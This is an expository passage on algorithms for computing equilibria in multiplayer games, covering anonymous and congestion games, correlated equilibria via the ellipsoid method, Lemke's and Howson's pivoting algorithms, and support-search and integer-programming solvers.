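Few kinds of game with more than two players have fast algorithms for approximate Nash equilibria. Maddila and colleagues list zero-sum polymatrix games, potential games and games between a team and its adversaries. Games where each player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action also qualify, if each player has few actions. Correlated equilibria are much easier to find. A polynomial-time algorithm computes one exactly in every polymatrix game and in most other games with short descriptions.

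### Games where only the numbers matter

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to enter a new market. A firm that enters alone earns 1, a firm that enters along with others earns 0, and a firm that stays out earns 0.1. This is a symmetric game, in which all players have the same actions and payoff table, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. Nash proved that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. If each firm enters with probability p, a firm is indifferent between entering and staying out when the probability that the other nine all stay out is 0.1. So (1 − p)⁹ = 0.1, and p is about 0.226.

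In a symmetric equilibrium all players use the same strategy, so a game with ten players and two actions has one unknown probability instead of ten. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, use this to solve symmetric games with many players and few actions. Their algorithm tries every support for the common strategy and solves the equations that make all actions in the support equally good. With n players the equations have degree n − 1, but known methods can handle high degrees when there are few unknowns. The running time is polynomial in the length of the game's description and the number of digits of precision required, as long as the number of actions grows no faster than log n / log log n. With a constant number of players and many actions, finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

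In an anonymous game, payoffs still depend only on head counts, but each player may have a different payoff table. For example, two commuters may both care how crowded a road is but disagree about how bad a delay is. With 100 players and three actions, a symmetric game needs 15,150 payoffs and an anonymous game needs 100 times as many, which is still far fewer than the normal form needs. But players with different payoff tables may need different mixed strategies, so we can no longer solve for a single common one.

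Approximation algorithms instead use the fact that a player's expected payoff depends only on the probability distribution of the head counts. If two groups of opponents produce nearly the same distribution, they give the player nearly the same payoffs. For two actions, we can round all probabilities to multiples of 1/k and guess how many players use each multiple. This guess determines the distribution, so we can work out which multiples are nearly best responses for each player. A matching algorithm then checks whether we can assign each player one of these multiples while keeping to the guessed numbers. For fixed k, there are only polynomially many guesses to try.

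Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (*Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, 2007) gave a PTAS for Nash equilibria in anonymous games with two actions, and they later extended it to any fixed number of actions. They also showed that if one opponent's change of action alters a payoff by at most λ, a fast algorithm finds a pure approximate equilibrium with regret of order s²λ, where s is the number of actions.

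### How accurate can an algorithm for anonymous games be?

*Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a regret of $n^{-a}$ in $n$-player anonymous games, for any fixed number of actions and any fixed $a < 1$. It also proves that a polynomial-time algorithm for a regret of $n^{-1-\delta}$, for even one fixed $\delta > 0$, would yield an FPTAS. These results left open whether a regret of $1/n$ can be achieved in polynomial time.

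*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, October 2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium to accuracy 1/n, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. With three actions, the running time must grow at least like n raised to a power of almost log n. Known algorithms take quasi-polynomial time at this accuracy, so the problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard there, but the same hypothesis still rules out an FPTAS.

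Equilibria can be hard to compute even when players cannot tell their opponents apart. Payoffs in these games can depend on the whole distribution of the head count, not only its average. Suppose two opponents each go to North with probability ½. On average one of them goes there, the same as if one always went and the other never did. But both go with probability ¼ in the first case and never in the second. If a player is rewarded for finding both at North, the expected payoff therefore depends on the product of their probabilities, which a polymatrix game with two actions per player cannot express.

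Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, simulated a polymatrix game using payoffs that depend only on how many players choose each action. Player i plays two special actions with a total probability of about $\tau^i$, for a small τ, and the split between them encodes a number. Because these totals differ between players, the payoffs can be designed to depend on one player's number, even though they are based on the overall distribution. The smallest probabilities are tiny, so the proof shows PPAD-completeness only for exponentially small ε. It needed seven actions, which Cheng and colleagues reduced to five and Liu to two.

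Exact equilibria are harder still to compute, since they may require irrational probabilities even with three players and two actions each. Liu proved that finding one is FIXP-complete with three actions. FIXP is the class of problems that can be stated as finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. Finding an exact equilibrium of a general game with three or more players is also FIXP-complete.

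### Congestion games and minimum-cost flows

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route. The delay on each resource depends on how many players use it, and players want to minimise their total delay. Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and showed that they have a potential,

$$\Phi = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{c_e} d_e(k),$$

where $c_e$ is the number of users of resource e and $d_e(k)$ is the delay with k users. A driver who leaves a road with c users removes the term d(c), which is exactly the delay that driver had there. A driver who joins a road adds a term equal to their new delay. Every switch therefore changes Φ by the change in the driver's own delay, and a sequence of improving switches must end at a pure equilibrium, as in a coordination network.

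A congestion game is a coordination network with private costs when each extra user adds a fixed amount to a road's delay. Two drivers who share a road add the same amount to each other's delay, so each pair of drivers plays a coordination game. The rest of a driver's delay depends only on that driver's own route.

Improving switches may take exponentially long, and Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. But if all drivers travel between the same two points and delays never fall as traffic grows, we can minimise Φ directly. We replace each road with n copies that each hold one car and have costs d(1), d(2), up to d(n). Sending n cars through this network at the lowest total cost is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which polynomial-time algorithms find a solution in whole numbers of cars. The minimum-cost flow fills the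 copies of each road in order, so its cost is Φ.

For example, four drivers can each take a narrow road, where the trip takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, or a motorway, where it always takes 25 minutes. The copies of the narrow road have travel times of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and each copy of the motorway has a travel time of 25. The four shortest times are 10, 20, 25 and 25, so two drivers take each road. No driver would save time by switching, because those on the narrow road take 20 minutes and would take 25 on the motorway, while those on the motorway take 25 and would take 30 on the narrow road.

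The solution minimises Φ rather than the total travel time. The drivers spend 90 minutes in total, but would spend only 85 if just one took the narrow road. The method also requires the drivers to be interchangeable. If they have different starting points and destinations, we need a separate flow for each kind of trip, and finding whole-number flows that together minimise Φ is NP-hard in general.

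### Computing a correlated equilibrium

For other games, we can look for a correlated equilibrium instead. Its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so linear programming finds one quickly if the input lists all payoffs. But a game with ten players and five actions each has 9,765,625 outcomes, and the linear program has a variable for each. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to solve this program without writing it out in full.

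Let $x_s$ be the probability of outcome s. The matrix U has a row for every player and every possible switch from one action to another. Its entry for outcome s is what the player loses by making that switch, or zero if the player's action in s is not the one the switch replaces. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy Ux ≥ 0. Consider the program

$$\max \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ux \ge 0,\ x \ge 0.$$

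If it has any nonzero solution, we can scale that solution up without limit, or scale it to add up to 1 and obtain a correlated equilibrium. By duality, such a solution exists exactly when the dual constraints

$$U^T y \le -1, \qquad y \ge 0$$

have no solution. The dual has one variable for each switch, only 200 in the example, but a constraint for every outcome. A solution would assign weights to the switches so that the weighted gains from switching added up to at least 1 in every outcome.

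To refute any proposed weights, we treat each player's weights as the rates at which the player randomly moves between actions, and find a stationary distribution, which these moves leave unchanged. For example, if the weight is 3 for moving from North to South and 1 for moving back, the stationary distribution puts probability ¼ on North. Suppose all players draw their actions independently from their stationary distributions. The moves do not change how often anyone plays each action, so the average gain from switching is zero, and the gain cannot be at least 1 in every outcome.

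The algorithm combines this argument with the ellipsoid method, which searches for a solution to linear inequalities inside a shrinking region. At each step it tests the region's centre, finds an inequality that the centre violates, and discards the part of the region where the inequality fails. Here, the independent distribution gives this inequality as a weighted average of the dual constraints. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call the method "ellipsoid against hope" because they run it on a problem they know has no solution.

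After polynomially many steps, the region is too small to contain a solution, and the collected inequalities contradict each other. By duality, some mixture of the corresponding independent distributions is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights. The mediator can then draw one distribution from the mixture and draw each player's action independently from it.

### What the algorithm needs

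The algorithm needs a list of each player's actions and a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players randomise independently. Polymatrix games meet the second requirement because a player's expected payoff is the sum of their expected payoffs from the two-player games.

For congestion games, we can compute the probability of each number of users on a road by adding one player at a time. But if a player in a network of two-player games received only the largest of their payoffs instead of the sum, we could no longer use linearity of expectation to compute their expected payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left the complexity of that variant open.

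The first requirement can fail in road networks. Thirty pairs of parallel roads, one pair after another, contain only 60 roads but more than a billion routes. In *Multilinear Games*, Chan, Jiang and colleagues avoid listing the routes by recording only the probability that a player uses each road. This is enough when payoffs are linear in each player's choice of roads, given the others' choices. They can then find a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if they can quickly compute both how payoffs change with these probabilities and a player's best route.

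### From an approximate mixture to an exact one

The original algorithm had a numerical flaw. The averaged inequalities can have longer coefficients than the original dual constraints, so the ellipsoid method may stop before proving that they contradict each other. In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010), Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar gave a symmetric game with three players and two actions each where the algorithm fails to find an exact solution. Its only correlated equilibrium that mixes symmetric independent distributions has irrational probabilities. They later withdrew the paper, but Papadimitriou acknowledged the flaw.

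Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the algorithm by replacing each independent distribution with a single outcome. They start with the stationary distributions, under which the weighted loss from switching averages zero. They then fix the players' actions one at a time, choosing each action to keep the average loss at zero or above. Such an action exists because the current average loss is a weighted average over the player's actions. The final outcome gives one of the original dual constraints, so the coefficients never grow.

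The result is an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. In the example with ten players, it gives positive probability to at most 201 of the 9,765,625 outcomes. But for whole-number payoffs up to 100, the simple bound on running time in the proof allows roughly 40 quadrillion ellipsoid steps, although Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that one could tighten it.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a simpler and more general version. It treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a mediator, who chooses outcomes, and an opponent, who chooses deviations. The mediator needs only a good enough reply to each deviation, not the best one, which may be NP-hard to find. The method also covers some correlated equilibria of sequential games such as poker. For moderate accuracy, no-regret learning is an alternative, as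 in zero-sum polymatrix games.

The algorithms find a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily one with a high total payoff. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for polymatrix and congestion games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that this problem takes polynomial time for anonymous games and for graphical games of bounded treewidth, where we can group outcomes into a manageable number of classes.

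### Why this does not give a Nash equilibrium

A mixture of independent distributions is usually not independent itself. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' separate probabilities from a correlated equilibrium still form a Nash equilibrium, but this fails in other games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden illustrate correlated equilibria with two drivers who approach a crossing:

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
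|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 1 |
| Go | 5 | 0 |

The table shows one driver's payoffs, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both stop, only the first goes, or only the second goes. Neither driver gains by disobeying. A driver told to go knows the other will stop, so going is best. A driver told to stop thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so both actions earn 2.5 on average.

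Each driver stops with probability 2/3. If they randomised independently with that probability, stopping would earn 3 and going would earn 10/3, so each would rather always go. They would also both go one time in nine, an outcome the mediator never recommends. In the game's only equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each stops with probability 1/2.

### Between correlated and Nash equilibria

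Two recent notions of correlated equilibrium restrict what a mediator's recommendations may reveal. In a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, a player's expected payoff from following a recommendation is the same whatever the mediator recommends. In an information-value-free correlated equilibrium, a player earns no more from following the recommendations than from always playing the best single action. Every Nash equilibrium has both properties.

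Suppose two friends each earn 1 for meeting at either café, and a mediator tosses a coin to choose which one to send them both to. Each friend earns 1 whichever café is recommended, so this is a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium. But a friend who ignored the recommendations and always went to North would earn only ½ on average, so the recommendations are valuable. If meeting at North were worth 2 and meeting at South 1, the payoff would depend on the recommendation, and the equilibrium would no longer have the constant-expectation property.

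| Equilibrium | Fixed number of players, all payoffs listed | Polymatrix games with many players |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Exact in polynomial time | Exact in polynomial time |
| Information-value-free | Exact in polynomial time | PPAD-complete at constant ε |
| Constant-expectation | FPTAS, but PPAD-hard at exponentially small ε | PPAD-hard at constant ε |
| Nash | PPAD-complete, no FPTAS unless P = PPAD | PPAD-complete at constant ε |

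Anagnostides and colleagues studied the constant-expectation notion in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* because players may receive recommendations several rounds in advance. Suppose one friend can earn 1.25 by staying at home, or go out and earn 2 at North or 1 at South, for an average of 1.5. Going out is better on average, but a friend who knows that the mediator will choose South would stay at home. Constant expectations remove this incentive because the recommendation does not change what the friend expects to earn.

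For a fixed number of players, one algorithm guesses each player's constant payoff to within ε and solves a linear program for each combination of guesses. With three players and ε = 0.01, it solves about a million programs. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, and the hardness result for polymatrix games makes it unlikely that another algorithm can avoid this growth.

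The hardness proof starts with a polymatrix game with two actions per player. Let d be a player's gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0, which depends on the neighbours' actions. In the exact version of the argument, the new game can give a payoff of ½ + d/4 for action 0 and ½ + d/2 for action 1. Action 1 is still better exactly when d is positive. A player told to choose 1 will obey only if d is at least 0 on average, and so expects a payoff of at least ½. A player told to choose 0 will obey only if d is at most 0 on average, and so expects at most ½.

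If the mediator sometimes recommends each action, constant expectations force both payoffs to be ½, so d averages zero after either recommendation and the player is indifferent between the two actions. If the mediator always recommends the same action, that action is a best response to the neighbours' average behaviour. In both cases, d depends on the neighbours only through their separate probabilities, because the original game is polymatrix. These probabilities therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

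Hartline, Wang and Zhang introduced information-value-free equilibria in 2026 to study whether pricing algorithms can coordinate without valuable information about their competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) proved that finding one in a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete at some constant accuracy, even when each player has at most three neighbours and a constant number of actions.

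The proof makes players also forecast their neighbours' actions. A forecast q of an action a, which is 0 or 1, earns 1 − (q − a)². Suppose a player's recommendation implies that a neighbour will choose 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. Forecasting that probability earns 0.91 on average, while always forecasting 0.5 earns 0.75. So if recommendations must have no value, they cannot change what players believe about their neighbours, and the players' separate probabilities again give a Nash equilibrium. Each forecast concerns only one neighbour, so the new game is still polymatrix.

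This hardness does not apply to zero-sum polymatrix games because all their correlated equilibria are information-value-free. By the linear-programming argument for these games, each player gets the same payoff from following the recommendations as from playing the best fixed action.

For general many-player games, Anagnostides and Zheng also proved a lower bound that requires no complexity assumption. An algorithm that can only query the payoffs at chosen outcomes needs exponentially many queries to find an information-value-free correlated equilibrium, even at constant accuracy. So no learning process that relies on such observations can reach one quickly in every game.

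The coarse version is easier, because players only compare obeying with committing to a fixed action in advance. Some no-regret algorithms, such as regret matching, give an FPTAS because they ensure that no fixed action would have done noticeably better for a player. At exponentially small ε, the equilibrium problem is in CLS, but it is at least as hard as the P-matrix linear complementarity problem, for which researchers have sought a polynomial-time algorithm for decades. Anagnostides and Zheng conjecture that the equilibrium problem is CLS-complete.

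## How are polymatrix games solved when no fast algorithm is known?

Solvers for general polymatrix games may need exponential time in the worst case, but they often finish much sooner. Some solve a sequence of linear systems that leads to an exact equilibrium, and others search through the players' possible supports. If a small regret is acceptable, methods that gradually reduce the largest regret of any player can handle bigger games.

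### Writing the equilibrium conditions in pairs

At an equilibrium, every action either has probability zero or is a best response. A linear complementarity problem is made up of such either-or conditions. The input is a square matrix M and a vector q, and the task is to find a vector z such that

$$z \ge 0, \qquad w = q + Mz \ge 0, \qquad z_k w_k = 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

To put a polymatrix game in this form, we turn payoffs into costs. We pick a positive number K larger than every entry in the payoff tables and set $C^{ij} = K - A^{ij}$. If two players don't interact, every entry of $A^{ij}$ is zero, and we treat a player's table against themselves in the same way. With n players, each action of player i then costs nK minus its payoff, so the cheapest actions are the best responses. Let C be the matrix of all these tables, and let E have one row per player, with a 1 for each of that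 player's actions and zeros elsewhere. The problem is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} C & -E^T \\ E & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix},$$

where x lists all the players' probabilities and v has one number per player.

The upper rows require every action of player i to cost at least $v_i$, and exactly $v_i$ if the player uses it. The lower rows require i's probabilities to add up to at least 1, and exactly 1 if $v_i$ is positive. Player i must therefore use some action, and that action costs $v_i$. All costs are positive, so $v_i$ is positive and the probabilities add up to exactly 1. Every solution is therefore an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives a solution.

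A game with ten players and five actions each has 60 pairs $(z_k, w_k)$. If each $v_i$ is the lowest cost among player i's actions, the products $z_k w_k$ sum to the players' total regret, which is what the linear program for zero-sum games minimises.

*Polymatrix Games* (Savani, 2015) lists three ways to translate polymatrix games into complementarity problems, by Howson, by Eaves, and by Miller and Zucker. All three treat every pair of players as connected, giving zero payoffs to pairs that do not interact. This is wasteful for sparse networks. With 1,000 players who each have two actions and three neighbours, the payoff tables have 12,000 entries, but the matrix C has four million.

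### Why some equilibrium has rational probabilities

Fixing which member of each pair is zero, like fixing the supports, leaves a linear system. Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one of these systems has a solution. If the payoffs are rational, the systems have rational coefficients, so some equilibrium has rational probabilities that can be written with polynomially many digits.

The argument fails when payoffs depend on three players jointly. Suppose three firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 1 if it enters alone, 0 if it enters with others and ½ if it stays out. If all three enter with probability p, they are indifferent when (1 − p)² = ½, so p = 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational. The game would be polymatrix if each rival's entry reduced an entering firm's earnings by ½. The firms would then be indifferent when 1 − p = ½, so p = ½.

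The first version also has equilibria with rational probabilities, such as one firm entering for certain while the others stay out, but Nash's three-player poker game has no such equilibria. *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) therefore represents the probabilities in general games as roots of polynomials.

### Lemke's algorithm

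Lemke's algorithm adds one variable, $z_0$, which relaxes all the inequalities at once:

$$w = q + Mz + d z_0 \ge 0,$$

where d is a vector of positive numbers. If z is zero and $z_0$ is large, every inequality holds. The algorithm starts on this ray and lowers $z_0$ until some $w_k$ reaches zero. It then lets the partner $z_k$ rise, adjusting the other nonzero variables so that the equations still hold. When another variable reaches zero, its partner rises next. Each such exchange is a pivot, as in the simplex method for linear programming. The algorithm stops when $z_0$ reaches zero, because the original conditions then hold.

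Savani traces the algorithm on a small two-player game, which we can describe as a choice of cafés. Two friends earn 2 each if they eat in different places, 1 each if they both go to North and nothing if they both go to South. The game treats them alike, so we can look for one strategy that both use. Subtracting the payoffs from 3 gives the costs. If we also divide the probabilities by v, the problem shrinks to two pairs:

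$$w_1 = -1 + 2z_1 + z_2 + 2z_0, \qquad w_2 = -1 + z_1 + 3z_2 + z_0.$$

As $z_0$ falls, $w_2$ reaches zero first, at $z_0 = 1$. Its partner $z_2$ now rises. To keep $w_2$ at zero, $z_0$ must equal $1 - 3z_2$, which makes $w_1 = 1 - 5z_2$. So $w_1$ reaches zero at $z_2 = 0.2$, and its partner $z_1$ rises next. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ both at zero, $z_2$ stays at 0.2 and $z_0 = 0.4 - z_1$.

| Variable that rises or enters | Variable that reaches zero | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_0$ |
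|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_0$ | $w_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_2$ | $w_1$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $z_1$ | $z_0$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Rescaling 0.4 and 0.2 to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 2/3 for North and 1/3 for South. A friend then earns 4/3 at either café. The game also has two equilibria in which the friends go to different cafés for certain, but the reduced problem can't represent them because it assumes the friends use the same strategy.

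### Why the path ends at an equilibrium

At each stop before the end, exactly one pair has both members at zero. The path arrives when one of them falls to zero and leaves by raising the other, so every stop has only two exits. The path therefore can't loop back, as in the End-of-the-Line puzzle, and must either reach a solution or go off to infinity. Ties, where several variables reach zero together, could break this argument, but a standard lexicographic rule resolves them consistently.

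For polymatrix games we can rule out the escape to infinity. Suppose x, v and $z_0$ grew forever in nonnegative directions $\bar x$, $\bar v$ and $\bar z_0$, and let $\bar z$ combine $\bar x$ and $\bar v$. Since one member of each pair must stay at zero,

$$\bar x^T C \bar x + \bar z_0\, d^T \bar z = 0.$$

The terms with $\bar v$ cancel because E appears in M once with each sign. Every entry of C is positive, so $\bar x$ must be zero. If $\bar v$ were not zero, $\bar z_0$ would have to be zero, and some player's $v_i$ would rise without limit while the costs that bound it stayed fixed. That is impossible, so $\bar v$ is zero and only $z_0$ can grow. The only such ray is the one where the algorithm started.

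Miller and Zucker proved that Lemke's algorithm solves polymatrix games (*Copositive-plus Lemke algorithm solves polymatrix games*, 1991). They came to the problem through work on visual labelling and artificial neural networks, where finding a stable state can be equivalent to finding an equilibrium.

The path may still be exponentially long. Morris found exponentially long Lemke paths in 1994, and *Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2015) gives a simple construction of two-player games on which support enumeration and the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a relative of Lemke's, both take exponentially many steps. There is probably no shortcut to the end of the path either, because computing the particular equilibrium that Lemke–Howson would find is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, as *An Empirical Study on Computation of Exact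 and Approximate Equilibria* (Igwe, 2018) notes. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is only PPAD-complete.

Such long paths seem to be rare in applications. In *Efficient Simplex-like Methods for Equilibria of Nonsymmetric Analog Networks*, Miller and Zucker (1992) compare pivoting for polymatrix games with the simplex method, whose number of steps is exponential in the worst case but usually grows like a low power of the input size.

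### Howson's algorithm adds one player at a time

Howson's older algorithm also pivots through a complementarity problem, but it starts with every player at a fixed action and frees the players one by one. After freeing each one, it looks for an equilibrium among all the freed players while the rest keep their starting actions.

In the first café game, Ana wants to eat with Ben, Ben gets 1 point for Ana's company and 2 for Cleo's, and Cleo wants to avoid Ana. Let a, b and c be their probabilities of going to North, and suppose everyone starts there. When the algorithm frees Ana, she stays because Ben is at North. Ben also stays because both of the others are there. Cleo would rather leave, so the algorithm moves her gradually towards South while keeping Ana and Ben in equilibrium with each other.

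| Movement | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo moves towards South until Ben is indifferent | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| Ben moves towards South until Ana is indifferent | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Ana moves towards South until Cleo is indifferent | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the last row, Cleo must move back towards North as Ana leaves it, to keep Ben indifferent. Until the end, Cleo sometimes goes to North although South is better for her. The path violates no other equilibrium condition. Once Ana reaches ½, South is no longer better for Cleo, so all three are in equilibrium.

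QuantEcon, an open-source Python library for economics, implements this algorithm. Users can choose the starting actions and limit the number of pivots. Under the implementation's rules, the café game takes six pivots: one for Ana, one for Ben and four for Cleo. The library's example, matching pennies, takes four.

Sometimes the path for a newly freed player leads back to that player's starting action without reaching an equilibrium. The program then returns to the smaller group, continues along that group's path to a different equilibrium, and tries to free the player again from there. Miller and Zucker's analysis suggests that Lemke's algorithm is more efficient than this recursive procedure.

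### Searching through supports

Support enumeration guesses which actions each player uses and checks whether an equilibrium with those supports exists. For supports $S_1, \dots, S_n$, we need probabilities x and payoffs $v_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i(s, x_{-i}) = v_i \ \text{ for } s \in S_i, \qquad u_i(s, x_{-i}) \le v_i \ \text{ for } s \notin S_i,$$

with zero probability outside the supports. In a polymatrix game this is a linear feasibility problem, so each guess is quick to check, while general games with three or more players need a nonlinear solver.

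Guessing supports is difficult because there are so many combinations. A player with ten actions has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible supports, so three such players have about 1.07 billion combinations. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) reduce the work in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* by trying combinations in a good order and discarding some early.

Their algorithm tries small supports first. With more than two players, it sorts the combinations of support sizes by their total, and breaks ties in favor of sizes that are similar across players. Three players with ten actions each have only 1,000 combinations of supports in which each player uses one action, but about 16 million in which each uses five. For two players, the algorithm sorts first by how similar the sizes are and then by their total, because in a common model of random games almost all equilibria have supports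 of equal size.

The algorithm fixes one player's support at a time. After each choice, it looks for actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do within their remaining options. Such an action can't be in an equilibrium's support, so the algorithm removes it and checks again. If a player has no suitable support left, the algorithm backtracks.

In the first café game, this leaves only one of the 27 combinations. If Ana always goes to North, Cleo must go to South, so Ben follows Cleo, and Ana would do better at South. The same reasoning rules out Ana always going to South, so she must mix. Ben must then mix too, since otherwise Ana would follow him. He mixes only if Cleo does, because her company is worth more to him than Ana's. The algorithm therefore solves one linear system, for the combination in which all three use both cafés, and finds the equilibrium.

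The pairwise structure also makes these checks fast. To test whether action r is always worse than action s, we can go through the neighbours one at a time to find the largest possible value of r's payoff minus s's, as in the test for zero-sum games.

Porter and colleagues tested their algorithms on games from GAMUT, which generates many kinds of game from the literature, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. In two-player games with 300 actions per player, support search had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson in every family they reported. In six-player games with five actions per player, it had the lowest median time of three methods in all 22 families, four of which were polymatrix. The other two methods were simplicial subdivision, which follows a path through a fine grid of strategies, and Govindan and Wilson's method, which follows an equilibrium while gradually changing the game.

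Much of this success comes from the test games, since many have a pure equilibrium and support search checks for those first. But the search also did well in some families where pure equilibria were less common, because these games often had other equilibria with small supports. It did poorly when the players' payoffs were negatively correlated. These games have fewer equilibria, and the supports tend to contain about half of each player's actions, the size for which there are the most possible supports.

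### Handing the choices to an integer solver

We can also leave the choice of supports to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer (2005), in *Mixed-Integer Programming Methods for Finding Nash Equilibria*, introduced this approach for two players. It carries over to polymatrix games because an action's payoff is still linear in the other players' probabilities. For each player i and action s, a variable $b_i(s)$ is either 0 or 1, and the conditions are

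$$0 \le v_i - u_i(s, x_{-i}) \le U_i\, b_i(s), \qquad 0 \le x_i(s) \le 1 - b_i(s).$$

Here $v_i$ is player i's best payoff, and $U_i$ is a number at least as large as any possible gap between two of i's payoffs. The action s must be a best response if $b_i(s)$ is 0, and must have probability zero if $b_i(s)$ is 1. A game with ten players and five actions each needs 50 of these variables. The solver fixes some of them, uses linear programming to check whether the rest can still satisfy the constraints, and abandons that branch of the search if they cannot.

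Sandholm and colleagues found that their integer program was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than support search on GAMUT games. When they generated games that had only equilibria with medium-sized supports, the integer program was far faster than support search but slower than Lemke–Howson. A good choice of solver therefore depends on the size of the supports, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

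The integer program can search for a particular equilibrium, whereas Lemke's algorithm returns whichever one lies at the end of its path. To find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, we maximise the sum of the $v_i$, which is linear even though the players' payoffs contain products of probabilities. Finding this equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so the integer solver may take a very long time to prove that no better one exists.

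### Exact pivoting against approximate descent

A 2016 study by Deligkas and colleagues compared Lemke's algorithm with the descent method on games from several applications. Lemke's algorithm found exact equilibria of fairly large games in a reasonable time. The descent method handled much larger games and found high-quality approximate equilibria, even though it guarantees only a regret of about one half.

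Results also depend on the test games. The researchers built an open library, Polymatrix-Games, because GAMUT had too few games that were hard for approximation algorithms. Igwe, one of the researchers, also found games where the descent method performs badly in graph transduction, a machine learning task that spreads labels from a few labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones. In the corresponding polymatrix game, each example is a player, the actions are the possible labels, and two players earn more for choosing the same label if their examples are more similar. Labelled examples keep their labels. The descent method can therefore perform badly in a practical application, not only on artificial games.

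In 2022 Fargier and colleagues compared support enumeration with an algorithm that Wilson proposed in 1971. Wilson's algorithm follows a path as Howson's does, but it also covers games whose payoffs aren't sums over pairs of players, so each step may require solving polynomial equations. The tests used random games with three to seven players and two to four actions each, in which payoffs either depended on all players jointly or were sums over groups of three. The researchers removed games with pure equilibria, then gave each algorithm five minutes per game.

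Support enumeration was faster with two actions and up to six players. Path-following was faster with three or more actions, where there are more possible supports. The shorter description of games built from groups of three did not help, because its extra variables added more time than its simpler equations saved. None of the test games was polymatrix. Polymatrix games have linear equations and need no extra variables, so both algorithms would need much less computation at each step.

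### Solving a general game through polymatrix games

Polymatrix solvers are also useful for games that are not polymatrix. Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Computing Nash Equilibria by Iterated Polymatrix Approximation*, approximate a general game by a polymatrix game that is accurate near the players' current strategies x. If player j switches to $y_j$ and everyone else stays at x, player i's payoff from action s changes in a way that is linear in $y_j$. Adding up these changes for all the other players gives

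$$u_i(s, y_{-i}) \approx u_i(s, x_{-i}) + \sum_{j \ne i} \big[u_i(s, y_j, x_{-ij}) - u_i(s, x_{-i})\big],$$

where $x_{-ij}$ stands for the current strategies of everyone except i and j. Each term in the sum is a payoff from a two-player game, and the first term depends only on i's own action.

Suppose Ana earns a point at North only if Ben and Cleo are both there. If they go to North with probabilities b and c, her expected payoff from going there is bc, which no polymatrix game can represent. If both probabilities are currently ½, the approximation is ½b + ½c − ¼. It is exact at b = c = ½, and at b = c = 0.6 it gives 0.35 instead of 0.36.

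The method finds an equilibrium of the approximate game by pivoting, builds a new approximation around that equilibrium, and repeats. If the strategies stop changing, they are an equilibrium of the original game, because each approximation is exact at the point it is built around. But the method may never converge, since the next equilibrium can lie far from the region where the approximation is accurate.

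## What are sampled-game methods, and what is their master problem?

Most of the solvers described so far need a list of every player's actions, but in many games that list is too long to use or infinite. A delivery company that can accept or refuse each of 50 orders has more than a quadrillion possible plans. A bidder who can name any price has infinitely many strategies, and a player in a video game can follow any policy that a neural network can represent. Sampled-game methods keep only a few strategies for each player, find an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, and use it to decide which strategies to add.

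The delivery company is a player in an integer programming game, where each player's strategies are the solutions of linear inequalities and some variables must be whole numbers. Dropping the whole-number requirement would make the strategies easier to handle, but *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, 2020) gives two examples where this changes the equilibria. In one, each player has only one permitted choice, but allowing fractions creates a second equilibrium where both take two-thirds of an item that is too heavy to take whole. In the other, allowing fractions lets a player take half of a very valuable item that would not fit whole, and none of the original equilibria remains.

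### The loop

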